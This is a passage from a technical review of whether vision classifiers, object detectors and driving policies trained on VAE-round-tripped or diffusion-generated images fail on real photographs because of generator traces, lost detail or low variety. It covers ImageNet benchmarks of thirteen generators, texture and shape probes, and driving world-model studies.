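The evidence that artifacts contribute is weaker than it seems. Stable Diffusion works on latents, so every altered image also went through the VAE, and the team did not test the VAE without added noise. Small details often distinguish aircraft types, and a VAE can lose them. Training on the altered images could therefore do harm even if the network does not use the decoder's pattern. The ImageNet result fits this explanation. Training on the altered ImageNet images did little harm, although at the same strength they should contain much the same decoder traces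 as the aircraft images.

The ImageNet classifier that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained did lose a few points from the VAE alone, but Geng and colleagues started with a network already trained on two billion real images, which may have made it less sensitive to the alterations.

Pixel-space diffusion models can process real images without a VAE. In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and removed it with EDM. They trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting images and tested it on real photographs. Accuracy was 89.52% with the original training images and fell to 88.84% when EDM performed the last 30 of its 100 denoising steps, 87.41% with the last 50, and 85.76% with the last 70. With fully generated images it was 84.15%.

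Yamaguchi and Fukuda attribute the decline to lost information. A classifier trained on real photographs became more certain about the altered images as the number of steps rose, so EDM was apparently making each image more typical of its class. Training on such images gives a network less practice with unusual examples. This explanation doesn't require a generator trace. It also shows a limit of the method, since making an image more typical slightly changes its content.

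They give two further reasons to think artifacts played little part, but neither is strong. First, a forensic classifier separated EDM's images from photographs with only 56% accuracy on pixels and 59% on frequencies. But the pretrained ResNet-50 in You and colleagues' tests separated them reliably, so they do differ. Second, heat maps of the regions that influenced each downstream classifier looked the same whether it was trained on real or altered images. But a trace spread evenly over the whole picture would not necessarily change such a map.

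### Reliance or lost information

A network trained on altered images may score lower on real ones for either of two reasons. It may rely on the trace, having learned to recognise objects partly by features that the generator added and that photographs lack. Or the alteration may have erased detail that would have helped with the task, so the network never learned to use that detail when it appears in photographs. Such a loss is a realistic possibility because VAE round trips remove fine detail.

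If a model relies on the trace, a developer could reduce that reliance by varying or masking the trace, for example by training on the output of several decoders. If the training images are instead missing information, masking the trace will not help, and the developer needs a better autoencoder or some real photographs.

The two causes can be separated by training one classifier on real photographs and another on round-tripped ones, then testing each on both kinds of image. The next table shows this comparison for the high-frequency classifiers of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, with images round-tripped through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 VAE. They measured the values in the first two rows. The last two rows are predictions for the cases in which one cause explains the whole loss.

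| Training images | Test images | Lost information only | Reliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Round-tripped | Real | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Round-tripped | Round-tripped | About 38% | About 52% |
| Real | Round-tripped | Below 51.6% | Below 51.6% |

The third row separates the two causes. If the round trip has erased the useful detail, passing the test images through the VAE as well cannot restore it, so accuracy stays low. If the detail is still useful but has changed form, accuracy recovers because the detail in the test images changes in the same way. The last row does not separate the causes, because a classifier trained on photographs may do worse either when detail is missing or when it looks unfamiliar.

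Intermediate results are also informative. If $A(r, v)$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on round-tripped ones, and the other combinations follow the same pattern, the loss on real images splits into two parts:

$$A(r,r) - A(v,r) = \big[A(r,r) - A(v,v)\big] + \big[A(v,v) - A(v,r)\big]$$

Only the difference in the first bracket remains when the training and test images match, so it measures lost information, and the difference in the second measures the mismatch. If the missing result were 48%, for example, lost information would account for 3.6 of the 14 points and mismatch for the other 10.4.

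The first bracket measures only the information in the image that a particular network can use. A round trip cannot add information about what a photograph shows, but it can make the photograph easier to classify by smoothing away distracting noise. The bracket could then be negative.

Jo and Bengio's experiment with filtered photographs shows why the matched condition matters. Their ordinary network made many errors on images without high frequencies, but a network trained on such images made few. The first network's errors therefore don't show that high frequencies were essential.

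### Studies that ran part of the test

Adamkiewicz and colleagues, Ravuri and Vinyals, and *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* tested their classifiers only on real images, so their results give the total loss but not its two parts.

Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, trained an ImageNet classifier only on images generated with VQ-VAE-2. It classified 54.83% of real test images correctly. When they passed those test images through the VQ-VAE-2 autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy rose to 58.74% without further training.

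The classifier must have done better because the test photographs now resembled its training images more closely, since the autoencoder had removed detail from the photographs and added no information about what they showed. The original mismatch between the photographs and the training images therefore accounted for about 4 of the 18 points that separated this classifier from one trained on photographs. Most of the remaining gap probably came from the content and variety of the generated images.

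Ravuri and Vinyals's classifier lost 3.2 points when trained on VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions. If it had gained as much from reconstructed test images as Razavi and colleagues' classifier did, the gain would have offset the whole loss. This suggests that the mismatch between training and test images was the main cause with this autoencoder. But the two classifiers were trained on different images, so we can't confidently infer how Ravuri and Vinyals's classifier would have performed on reconstructed test images.

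Experiments on medical images provide some evidence that autoencoders lose information. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compares classification of original and reconstructed microscope images, apparently with classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of image. For nine classes of tissue, the score was 96.31 with the originals and 94.36 with images reconstructed by the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder. Fine-tuning the autoencoder raised the second score to 95.73, recovering about 70% of the loss. For two types of breast cancer, the score fell from 94.89 to 92.89, but the uncertainties of more than 2.5 points are too large for a firm conclusion.

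If the training and test images did match, the loss for the tissue classes must have occurred because the standard autoencoder discarded or obscured detail that the classifier needed. Mismatch and this loss of detail may therefore both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task and the autoencoder. Microscope images differ greatly from the photographs on which developers usually train autoencoders, so the loss might be smaller for everyday scenes.

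All these figures are for classification. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained object detectors and segmentation networks, but only on fully generated images, not round-tripped ones. The results could differ for these tasks because the network has to locate boundaries precisely. An autoencoder that blurs or slightly moves an edge can change an object's outline, though it may not affect the object's class.

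### Adding the pattern without erasing detail

Even a complete two-by-two test would not prove that a network relies on a trace, because the second bracket also includes any harm from camera noise and fine texture that the network did not see in training. Such harm probably explains the VQ-VAE-2 result. Razavi and colleagues trained that decoder with squared error and no adversarial loss, and they point out that the generated images lack high-frequency signal and noise. Reconstructing the test photographs may have helped mainly by removing noise that confused the classifier.

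Rubio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sound. If a forensic detector does worse after they filter out part of a recording's spectrum, it may have lost a shortcut or a legitimate cue. They consider changes to the silent parts of a recording much easier to interpret, because silence contains little legitimate evidence of whether the speech is synthetic. Adding silence or noise before or after the speech had the largest effects in their experiments, and they conclude that the detectors used silence as a shortcut.

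Researchers could add a decoder's pattern to a photograph without passing the photograph through the decoder. They could estimate the pattern by averaging the residuals of many round-tripped images. If a classifier trained on round-tripped images does better on photographs with this pattern than on untouched ones, it must be using the pattern, because adding the pattern removes no camera noise. If the classifier instead improves when a mild blur removes some of the noise, unfamiliar detail is the more likely problem. The averaged pattern would not include texture that the decoder adapts to each image, so a negative result would not rule out reliance on other traces.

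Round trips could also test for a shortcut directly. A researcher could pass only the dog photographs through a VAE, then train a classifier on them and on untouched photographs of cats. This would reproduce the arrangement of Wimmer and colleagues' mixed training sets without their differences in image quality and variety. If the classifier then labels round-tripped cats as dogs and untouched dogs as cats, it has learned to use the difference between round-tripped and untouched images. Adding only the averaged pattern to the cat photographs would show whether the repeating pattern is enough to change the label, or whether the classifier responds to the missing camera detail instead.

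## Models trained only on generated images and tested on real ones

A classifier trained on round-tripped photographs, which keep their content, loses only a few points of accuracy on camera images. Classifiers trained on images generated from text lose far more, and with some recent generators nearly all their accuracy. These images differ from photographs in content, variety and style as well as in their traces, so we need to estimate how much of the loss the traces could explain.

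### Thirteen text-to-image generators

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. (Their conclusion mentions fourteen, but their results list thirteen.) With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt, and shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each set and tested it both on 50 photographs per class and on further images from the same generator. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs classified 73.0% of the real test images correctly, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing.

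| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on its own generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
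| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image output learned to classify new Qwen-Image pictures almost always correctly, but it misclassified nine in ten photographs. Accuracy on photographs generally fell with newer generators, though Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older 2.1. The three fast versions, which generate an image in four steps, were among the worst, but Qwen-Image came last even though it used the full 50 steps.

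High accuracy on generated images does not by itself show that a network relies on generator traces. A classifier trained on photographs also did comparatively well on the generated images. It could not have learned to associate a generator's trace with a particular class, so the images must contain ordinary features of the objects, probably in a typical and easily recognised form.

The pattern was the same for other tasks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM3, a segmentation model, to label the objects in both photographs and generated images, then trained object detectors on them. Average precision on photographs was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 after training on Qwen-Image images. The detector trained on Qwen-Image images scored 69.5 on images from that generator. For segmentation, the mean IoU on photographs fell from 75.2%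 after training on photographs to 49.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 12.6% with Qwen-Image images. These networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but having features suited to photographs did not prevent the loss.

### How much the decoder could explain

The VAE round trips allow a rough estimate of the decoder's share of the loss. Models trained on photographs that had passed through the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost about 2.5 points, while models trained on that generator's own images lost 27.5. If the decoder's effect simply adds to the generator's other effects, it accounts for about 9% of the loss. The same calculation gives 8% for SDXL and 4% for Flux-dev.

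The three VAEs account for almost the same loss, but the total loss almost doubles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux-dev. Something other than the decoder probably makes Flux-dev a much worse source of training images.

These percentages could underestimate the effect of traces in general, because round trips leave weaker peaks and none of the errors from the diffusion steps. The effects may also not be additive, since a network trained on a narrow range of pictures might depend more on the decoder's version of fine detail than one trained on the full variety of ImageNet. Still, traces would have to do roughly ten times as much damage in generated images as in round-tripped ones to explain the whole loss for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

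### Too little variety

Generated images of the same class tend to look alike, and this hurt accuracy in earlier experiments. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) replaced the training images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With class names as prompts and the generator's default settings, a ResNet-50 classified 43.1% of real test images correctly, compared with 87.4% after training on photographs. Some errors came from ambiguous class names. For "papillon", the generator produced butterflies, but the ImageNet class is a breed of dog. Most of the generated images also showed a single object in the centre.

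The guidance scale had a much larger effect than the wording of the prompt. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise once with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and once without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the result is the estimate made with the prompt. A larger value exaggerates the prompt's influence, which usually gives cleaner but more uniform pictures. Lowering $s$ from the default of 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy from 43.1% to 63.5%. The generator and its decoder stayed the same, so the gain more likely came from greater variety, although strong guidance can also alter colour and contrast.

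Generating more images helped less. When each prompt included a dictionary definition, accuracy was 64.8% with as many images as in the real dataset, 72.4% with ten times as many and 73.3% with fifty times as many. Accuracy leveled off about 14 points below the result from training on photographs.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety in the features of CLIP. Around each photograph $i$, they defined a neighbourhood that contains images with similar features. If $n_i$ is the number of generated images in that neighbourhood and there are $N$ photographs, then

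$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : n_i \ge 1\}, \qquad \text{density} \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

For example, take ten photographs and ten generated images. If each photograph has one generated image nearby, coverage is 100% and the average count is 1. If all ten generated images instead fall where the neighbourhoods of four typical photographs overlap, each generated image counts four times, so the average count rises to 4 but coverage falls to 40%.

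In the benchmark, models were most accurate on photographs when trained on images from generators with high coverage and low density. Many of the worst generators had high density, as if they kept producing the same few typical pictures. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density and low coverage, so their images differed from most photographs in some other way. SDXL, for instance, tends to produce art-like images when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

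Coverage does not measure content alone. In a study by You and colleagues, features from networks with no forensic training were enough to tell generated images from photographs, and CLIP's features may also respond to the traces generators leave. A generated image with the right content could then fall outside a photograph's neighbourhood because of its texture.

The effect of better prompts is stronger evidence that variety matters. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences, then used these captions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy on photographs both rose considerably, most of all for the newer generators. (The paper is inconsistent about density, reporting that it fell in one passage and that it improved along with coverage in another.) Captions do not change the decoder, so it must leave much the same traces with either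 kind of prompt. With only 100 captions per class and five images for each, the generators that had gained most from captions gained less, which suggests that the number of different prompts matters as well as their length.

This is a best case, because a developer who has no photographs cannot caption them. Hennicke, Adriano and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, went further and gave the generator a CLIP encoding of each real photograph instead of text. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 40.3% to 66.6%, closing 26 points of the 47-point gap with training on photographs. They warn that the encodings may contain more information about the photographs than any text could.

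Some of the remaining loss would also occur with photographs from another source. To study how generated images affect datasets collected from the web, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, replaced a growing share of every ImageNet class with Stable Diffusion images. As a control, they used images from WebVision, which was collected by searching Google and Flickr for the ImageNet class names. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's real test images.

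| Share of ImageNet replaced | With generated images | With WebVision images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% |

Replacing all of ImageNet with WebVision lowered accuracy by 14 points, so a drop of that size can occur without generated images. The other 46 points lost with generated images need another explanation. Hataya and colleagues attribute the loss at least partly to a lack of variety. They found that 79% of real test images resembled something in ImageNet's own training photographs, but only 34% resembled something in the generated set. More elaborate prompts raised that share to 45% and accuracy to 18.6%, but most of the loss remained.

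The 15.7% is also low for Stable Diffusion. Sariyildiz and colleagues reached 42.9% on the same thousand classes with definitions in the prompts and a low guidance scale. Such choices evidently greatly affect accuracy even when the generator's architecture stays the same.

Including a few photographs in each class improved accuracy greatly. When 80% of the training images were generated, the network scored only 3 points lower than when 80% came from WebVision. When the team kept just 5% of ImageNet, accuracy was 44.7% with those photographs alone, 52.1% when generated images replaced the rest, and 61.4% when WebVision images did. Adding generated images to the complete ImageNet did not improve accuracy, whereas adding them to CIFAR-10 generally helped a little in You and colleagues' experiment.

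### Probing texture and fine detail

Generated images could have a problem with texture as well as a lack of variety. To check for this, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained four more kinds of classifier, each of which received only part of the information in an image. They restricted the real test images in the same way.

- For structure, a ResNet-50 received depth maps, in which another network had estimated the distance to each point. These keep the shapes but remove colour and surface texture.
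- For texture, they used BagNet, which examines patches of 9 by 9 pixels separately and therefore cannot recognise an object's overall shape.
- For coarse and fine detail, a ResNet-50 received images filtered to keep only low or only high frequencies.

The gap between training on photographs and training on generated images was much wider for the texture classifier than for the structure classifier, and wider at high frequencies than at low ones. Using depth maps instead of ordinary colour images reduced the gap. Captions helped with structure and low frequencies but did little for texture or high frequencies. The textures therefore have a fault that better prompts can't repair, as we would expect if the fault came from the decoder or from how the diffusion model handles fine detail.

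The paper swaps its filter definitions, which would reverse its finding about frequencies if taken literally. But it also says that low-pass filtering removes the mismatched high frequencies, which makes sense only if the swap is a mistake.

Spectral peaks probably explain little of the high-frequency result, and a general mismatch in fine detail is the more likely cause. Most of the generators produced 512-pixel images, which the team then halved to 256. If a generator's decoder enlarges eightfold, halving moves its peaks at 1/8 and 1/4 cycles per pixel to 1/4 and 1/2, and good resizing software removes the higher ones. If the team filtered the 256-pixel images, the high-frequency set kept only frequencies above 0.4 cycles per pixel. This excludes the peak at 1/4, and resizing weakens the one at 1/2. The texture classifier, however, could have responded to the peak at 1/4, because a pattern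 that repeats every four pixels fits twice into a nine-pixel patch.

The probes cannot distinguish a generator's traces from a lack of variety in its textures. If every generated elephant has the same smooth skin, a texture classifier will fail on real elephants even if that skin is realistic. Depth maps remove colour and lighting as well as texture, so unnatural colour or lighting could cause part of the difference that the paper attributes to texture.

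An experiment by Hennicke and colleagues, however, suggests that fine texture is not the main problem. They repainted both the real and the generated training images of ImageNet-100 in the style of random paintings, a method Geirhos and colleagues had used to increase shape preference. Style transfer redraws the whole picture, so it should remove most of the original generator's fine traces, and it adds any traces of its own to both sets. Yet the accuracy gap between models trained on real images and those trained on generated ones grew slightly, from 23.0 points (87.8% against 64.8%) to 25.1 (75.6% against 50.5%).

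The two studies tested different things. Hennicke and colleagues modified only the training set and tested on ordinary photographs, so their networks also had to generalize from paintings to photographs. They also used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to the generator with the smallest loss in the later benchmark. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, at least, a gap of more than 20 points remained after most of the local texture was removed.

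Heavy random alteration of the training images could also hide fine traces. In the *Supplementary Material for Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz and colleagues report that switching to a stronger recipe raised accuracy by over 14 points for generated training images and less than one point for photographs. When Hennicke and colleagues compared the same two recipes at a lower guidance scale, the gains were 5.3 and 1.6 points. Compared with no alterations, the stronger recipe added about 18 points for both kinds of image, so it did not specifically repair a fault of generated images. Its many small crops may instead have made up for some of the variety that a high guidance scale removes.

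### Why these models can prefer shape

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, found that networks trained on generated images had a weaker texture bias than networks trained on photographs. We might expect the opposite if the networks relied on generated textures. They tested several published networks trained only on Stable Diffusion images, using the images by Geirhos and colleagues that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A vision transformer trained on generated images with class labels had a stronger shape bias than any of the classifiers trained on photographs, and a version of CLIP trained on generated images had the strongest shape bias of all.

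Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data. The vision transformer was trained on 16 million generated images, while the classifiers trained on photographs used 1.2 million. When the transformer was trained on only one million generated images, its shape preference was 39% instead of 56%. The comparison between CLIP models is fairer because each was trained on about 371 million images. The difference there was small, with a shape preference of 58% after training on generated images and 52% after training on photographs.

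Prompt wording mattered more than that. With 16 million images, shape preference was 45% when the prompts included captions, 56% with class names alone and 69% with standard templates such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the class name. All three used the same generator, so the decoder's traces can't explain the differences.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the shapes in generated images are varied, or that the textures are not varied enough and the networks learn to depend on shape instead. Another possibility is that the networks are worse at recognising real textures, which would raise their measured shape preference because the test counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 30 of 100 test images and the texture answer for another 30, so its shape preference is 50%. A second network also gives 30 shape answers,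 but it recognises only 10 of the textures because it learned what textures such as elephant skin look like from generated images. Its shape preference is 75%, although it is no better at recognising shapes.

A network can show a strong shape preference even if it has learned generated textures that don't match real ones. The textures in the test came from photographs, so the cue would be absent for a network that depends on a generator's version of fur. A more direct test would combine shapes with generated textures. If a network trained on generated images then switched to classifying by texture, and one trained on photographs did not, the first must have learned something specific to the generated textures.

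Singh and colleagues' tests with damaged images also count against the idea that these networks have simply learned to rely on shape. Other researchers have linked shape preference to better performance on noisy or blurred images, but the networks trained on generated images lost more accuracy on damaged images than those trained on photographs. Over ten kinds of damage, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 66% of its normal accuracy, while one that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on generated images kept 34%. For CLIP, the figures were 67% and 43%.

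JPEG compression alone reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on generated images from 42.9% to 7.1%, and that of the one trained on photographs from 80.1% to 47.0%. A network that depends on fine detail would be vulnerable to compression, but Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Photographs already contain noise, blur and compression, so networks trained on them have had some exposure to these corruptions. The two ResNet-50s were also trained with different recipes, which can itself affect robustness.

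### Which layers cause the loss

Traces are local patterns, so a natural place to look for their influence is a network's early layers, which respond to small regions. To do this, Hennicke and colleagues divided ResNet-50 into 18 blocks, trained the first ones on photographs, froze them, and trained the rest on generated images. They also ran the reverse experiment, with the first blocks trained on generated images and the rest on photographs.

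Taking up to 14 blocks from the network trained on photographs improved accuracy by at most 2.0 points over training on generated images alone. The next three blocks added 18.4 points. In the reverse experiment, taking the first 16 blocks from the network trained on generated images lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, but taking the 17th as well lowered it by another 11.3. Most of what the network learned from generated images was evidently useful for photographs, as long as its last layers were trained on photographs.

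Training a network's early blocks on generated images can help when real photographs are scarce. With one eighth of the real data, a network whose first 16 blocks were trained on generated images was about 7 points less accurate than one trained on all the photographs, compared with about 20 points for a network trained only on that eighth.

Sariyildiz and colleagues had a similar result on the full thousand classes. Their network recognised 42.9% of real test images. When they kept its features and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet's photographs, accuracy rose to 70.4%, compared with 75.8% for a standard network trained entirely on photographs. On ten other datasets, with a new final layer trained for each, the features learned from generated images averaged 68.4%, slightly above the 66.5% or less for features learned from photographs. Features learned from much cruder images, made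 in only five diffusion steps, also worked well on other datasets.

Hataya and colleagues tested features learned without labels. They trained MAE, which fills in missing image patches, on either ImageNet or generated images alone, then trained a final layer on photographs. Accuracy was 43.9% with ImageNet and 38.8% with generated images. This 5-point loss is far smaller than the 60 points lost by the ResNet-50 trained with labels, but much of the difference must come from the final layer, which learned from photographs in this experiment.

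The early layers were not poor at processing photographs, which suggests that they had not adapted mainly to traces. The networks may still have used the traces, because early layers can pass on information about a trace along with everything else, and the last layers determine how it affects the output. Hataya and colleagues could distinguish Stable Diffusion images from photographs with about 85% accuracy using the features of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, even though the radial spectra of the two sets overlapped almost completely. Last layers trained on generated images have access to such differences, but training them on photographs instead removes any reliance on traces that photographs lack.

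### Traces that vary with the class

In all these experiments, one generator made the images of every class, so a trace that is equally common in all classes cannot help a network predict the label. But the strength of a decoder's ripples depends on the latent, which depends on what the picture shows. Suppose that a strong ripple appears in 90% of generated images of furry animals and 30% of generated images of birds, with equal numbers of each. A generated image with a strong ripple is then three times as likely to show a furry animal as a bird. Since 10% of the furry animals and 70% of the birds lack a strong ripple, a generated image without one is seven times as likely to show a bird. Photographs lack the ripple, so every photograph, even one of a dog, would push a network trained on these images towards "bird".

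Coarser properties of generated images can also vary with the class. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that the prompt "pirate ship" often produced illustrations, so a network could learn to associate a drawn look with ships. This shortcut comes from the generator too, but a better prompt largely removed it.

None of the studies measured how much traces vary between classes or whether a classifier used the variation. The texture results are compatible with a classifier using it, since a BagNet that sees only small patches of generated images could easily learn class-specific ripples. Researchers could test this by decoding a generator's output with two different decoders that accept the same latents. The objects, poses and backgrounds would stay the same, and mainly the fine detail would change. A classifier trained on one version should do about as well on the other if it has learned the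 content, and clearly worse if it has learned one decoder's rendering of each class. In the second case, training on images from both decoders might help, but it would not add the variety that the generator failed to produce.

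## Driving perception and robot policies trained on generated images

A world foundation model is a large video generator that developers train on general video and then adapt to driving or robotics. They use the adapted versions, such as the driving model in *HelloWorld* (2026), to make training video of situations that are rare or expensive to record. None of the driving and robotics studies cited here isolates the effect of a generator's traces. Most report only whether generated video improved results on real cameras, and it usually did.

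### Generated driving video and real test clips

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu et al., 2025) generates new versions of labelled driving recordings. The software draws the recorded lanes, road edges and boxes around vehicles as a simple animation from the car's viewpoint. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-1, adapted to driving with about 20,000 hours of recordings, turns the animation into realistic video. A language model rewrites the text prompt for seven conditions, including night, rain, snow and fog. The layout stays the same, so the original labels still apply. Another model checks for visible faults, such as vanishing objects, and this step removed 3% of the clips.

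The team trained a network to find lanes, an object detector to find vehicles, and a policy to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. All the test clips were real. Waymo is a public driving dataset, and RDS is NVIDIA's own. The vehicle score is a form of average precision that also penalises errors in distance. The path error is the average distance between the actual path and the closest predicted one.

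| Task and real training clips | Real clips only | One generated clip per two real | One generated clip per real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, Waymo (F1) | 0.428 | 0.448 | 0.451 |
| Lanes, RDS, 2,000 clips (F1) | 0.532 | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Vehicles, Waymo | 0.446 | 0.459 | 0.439 |
| Vehicles, RDS, 2,000 clips | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Vehicles, RDS, 20,000 clips | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Vehicles, RDS, 2,000 clips, six cameras | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.219 |
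| Path error, RDS, 30,000 clips | 1.307 | 1.226 | 1.202 |
| Path error, RDS, 135,000 clips | 1.026 | 0.986 | 0.980 |

Generated clips helped in all eight rows at the lower ratio and in six at the higher one. With three generated clips per real one, the path error fell further, to 1.183 and 0.976. If a policy trained on this mix had depended strongly on the generator's traces, it would have done worse on real cameras.

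The two small drops at the higher ratio, for vehicles in Waymo and with six cameras, occurred only in the score that penalises errors in distance. Ordinary average precision rose slightly in both cases, from 0.625 to 0.627 and from 0.333 to 0.335. The object detectors apparently still found the vehicles but placed them less accurately. This could have happened because the generated vehicles did not quite match their labelled boxes, even if the detectors did not rely on generator traces.

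A trace was also of little use as a shortcut in this mixture, because each generated clip has the same lanes, vehicles and path as a real one, so detecting that a clip is generated does not help to predict its labels. A general mismatch between generated and real images could still have reduced the gains. Ren and colleagues' check for visible faults would not remove a faint trace, and they did not test whether the networks used one.

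In a second experiment, the team added 420,000 generated clips to 1,000 real clips that people had labelled. The generated clips were based on 52,000 other scenes, which had been labelled automatically. Average precision for vehicles rose by 14.5 points, about as much as the team would expect from nine times as many real clips. But the generated clips also added new traffic scenes, and the result doesn't show how much the original recordings of those scenes would have helped.

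### Comparisons with equal training time

Some reported gains from generated driving data may come from longer training. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies usually trained an object detector on generated images and then on real ones, which took twice as many passes through the data as training on real images alone. They therefore gave the baseline, trained only on real images, the same number of passes.

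The comparison used nuScenes, a public dataset with six cameras and 28,130 real training samples. Doubling the number of passes over the training data raised the mAP of an object detector trained only on real data from 34.5 to 38.4. With generated data and the same doubled training, mAP was 37.1 for Panacea and 38.1 for SubjectDrive, two earlier driving generators. Both had seemed to bring clear gains over the real-data detector trained with half as many passes. The comparison lists 35.4 for MagicDrive, but MagicDrive's overall nuScenes score is so much lower than the others that the figure may come from a different object detector.

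Traces could be one reason these generators brought no benefit, but Zeng and colleagues offer a simpler one. The generated videos repeated the layouts of real scenes, so they contained few new arrangements of objects. The team's own method, Dream4Drive, instead inserts a 3D model of a new object, such as a bus, into a recorded scene. A video generator then redraws the whole scene from maps of depth, surface direction and edges. Adding only 420 such samples, 1.5% of the number of real ones, raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 with normal training and from 38.4 to 38.7 with doubled training.

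In a further test at higher resolution, Zeng and colleagues compared their method with drawing the same 3D models directly onto the recorded images. The comparison bears on whether traces confined to an object are harmful, because only direct drawing makes the object stand out by its fine detail. Their method redraws the whole scene through the same decoder.

| Passes through the data | Real data only | Objects drawn directly | Whole scene redrawn |
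|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Redrawing the scene gave better results each time, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, as we would expect if traces in the directly drawn objects encouraged a shortcut. But Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the shadows and reflections that redrawing also adds. Even the directly drawn objects never lowered mAP compared with real data alone. They appeared in so few samples that their traces would not have helped a model much in finding labelled objects in general.

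### When a trace can predict an action

A developer who wants a policy to brake for rare hazards might generate most of the braking examples and use recordings for ordinary driving. The generator's trace would then predict braking, as it predicts a class when most of that class's images are generated.

Suppose 20 recorded clips show an indistinct shape at the roadside. The driver brakes at 6 m/s² in one and not at all in the other 19. The developer adds 180 generated clips with the same shape, and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² in all of them. If the policy minimises squared error and cannot tell generated clips from real ones, it will learn to brake at the average of all 200 clips, 5.4 m/s². If it can tell them apart, it will brake at 6 m/s² in generated clips but only 0.3 m/s² in real ones, the average of the 20 recordings. The generated clips would then have no effect on how the policy brakes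 on real roads. As with a mostly generated class, a test on held-out clips from the same mixture would not reveal the problem.

A policy's mistakes also affect its later inputs. If the car brakes late, it gets closer to the hazard than any driver did in the recordings, and the policy may not have been trained for that situation. The developer could remove the correlation by generating each hazard scene a second time without the hazard, with the car driving on. To check for the shortcut, they could pass recordings of empty roads through the generator's VAE and see whether the policy brakes more often on the results than on the originals.

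One of Ren and colleagues' experiments comes close to this situation. Their training set of 135,000 clips had few sharp left turns and few scenes with pedestrians or cyclists. They collected about 600 more real clips of these kinds for training and generated versions of them in different weather. At the highest setting, they added about 2,700 generated clips to the 600 real ones, so the generator's trace was associated with these situations.

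On real test clips, the path error fell from 0.774 to 0.692 for pedestrians and cyclists and from 1.269 to 1.186 for left turns. If the policy had learned only to turn left when it detected the trace, the generated clips could not have improved its predictions for real left turns. The result doesn't rule out some reliance on the trace, because the main training set also contained real examples of these situations and the error might have fallen further without the trace.

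### A driving policy that exploited image artifacts

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a shortcut that did affect a driving policy, although the artifacts did not come from a video generator. They work at comma.ai, whose openpilot software helps drivers steer ordinary cars. They trained a policy in a simulator that takes a recorded frame, estimates the distance to every point, and calculates what the camera would see from a slightly different position. This lets the policy practise returning to its lane after drifting out of it.

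The further the simulated camera moves from the recorded position, the more the image is distorted. The distortions therefore indicate how far the car has drifted, which largely determines how it should steer. Goff and colleagues report that the policy used this correlation, which they call "cheating or shortcut learning". Real camera images have no such distortions even when the car has drifted, so a policy that depended on them would have no cue to steer back.

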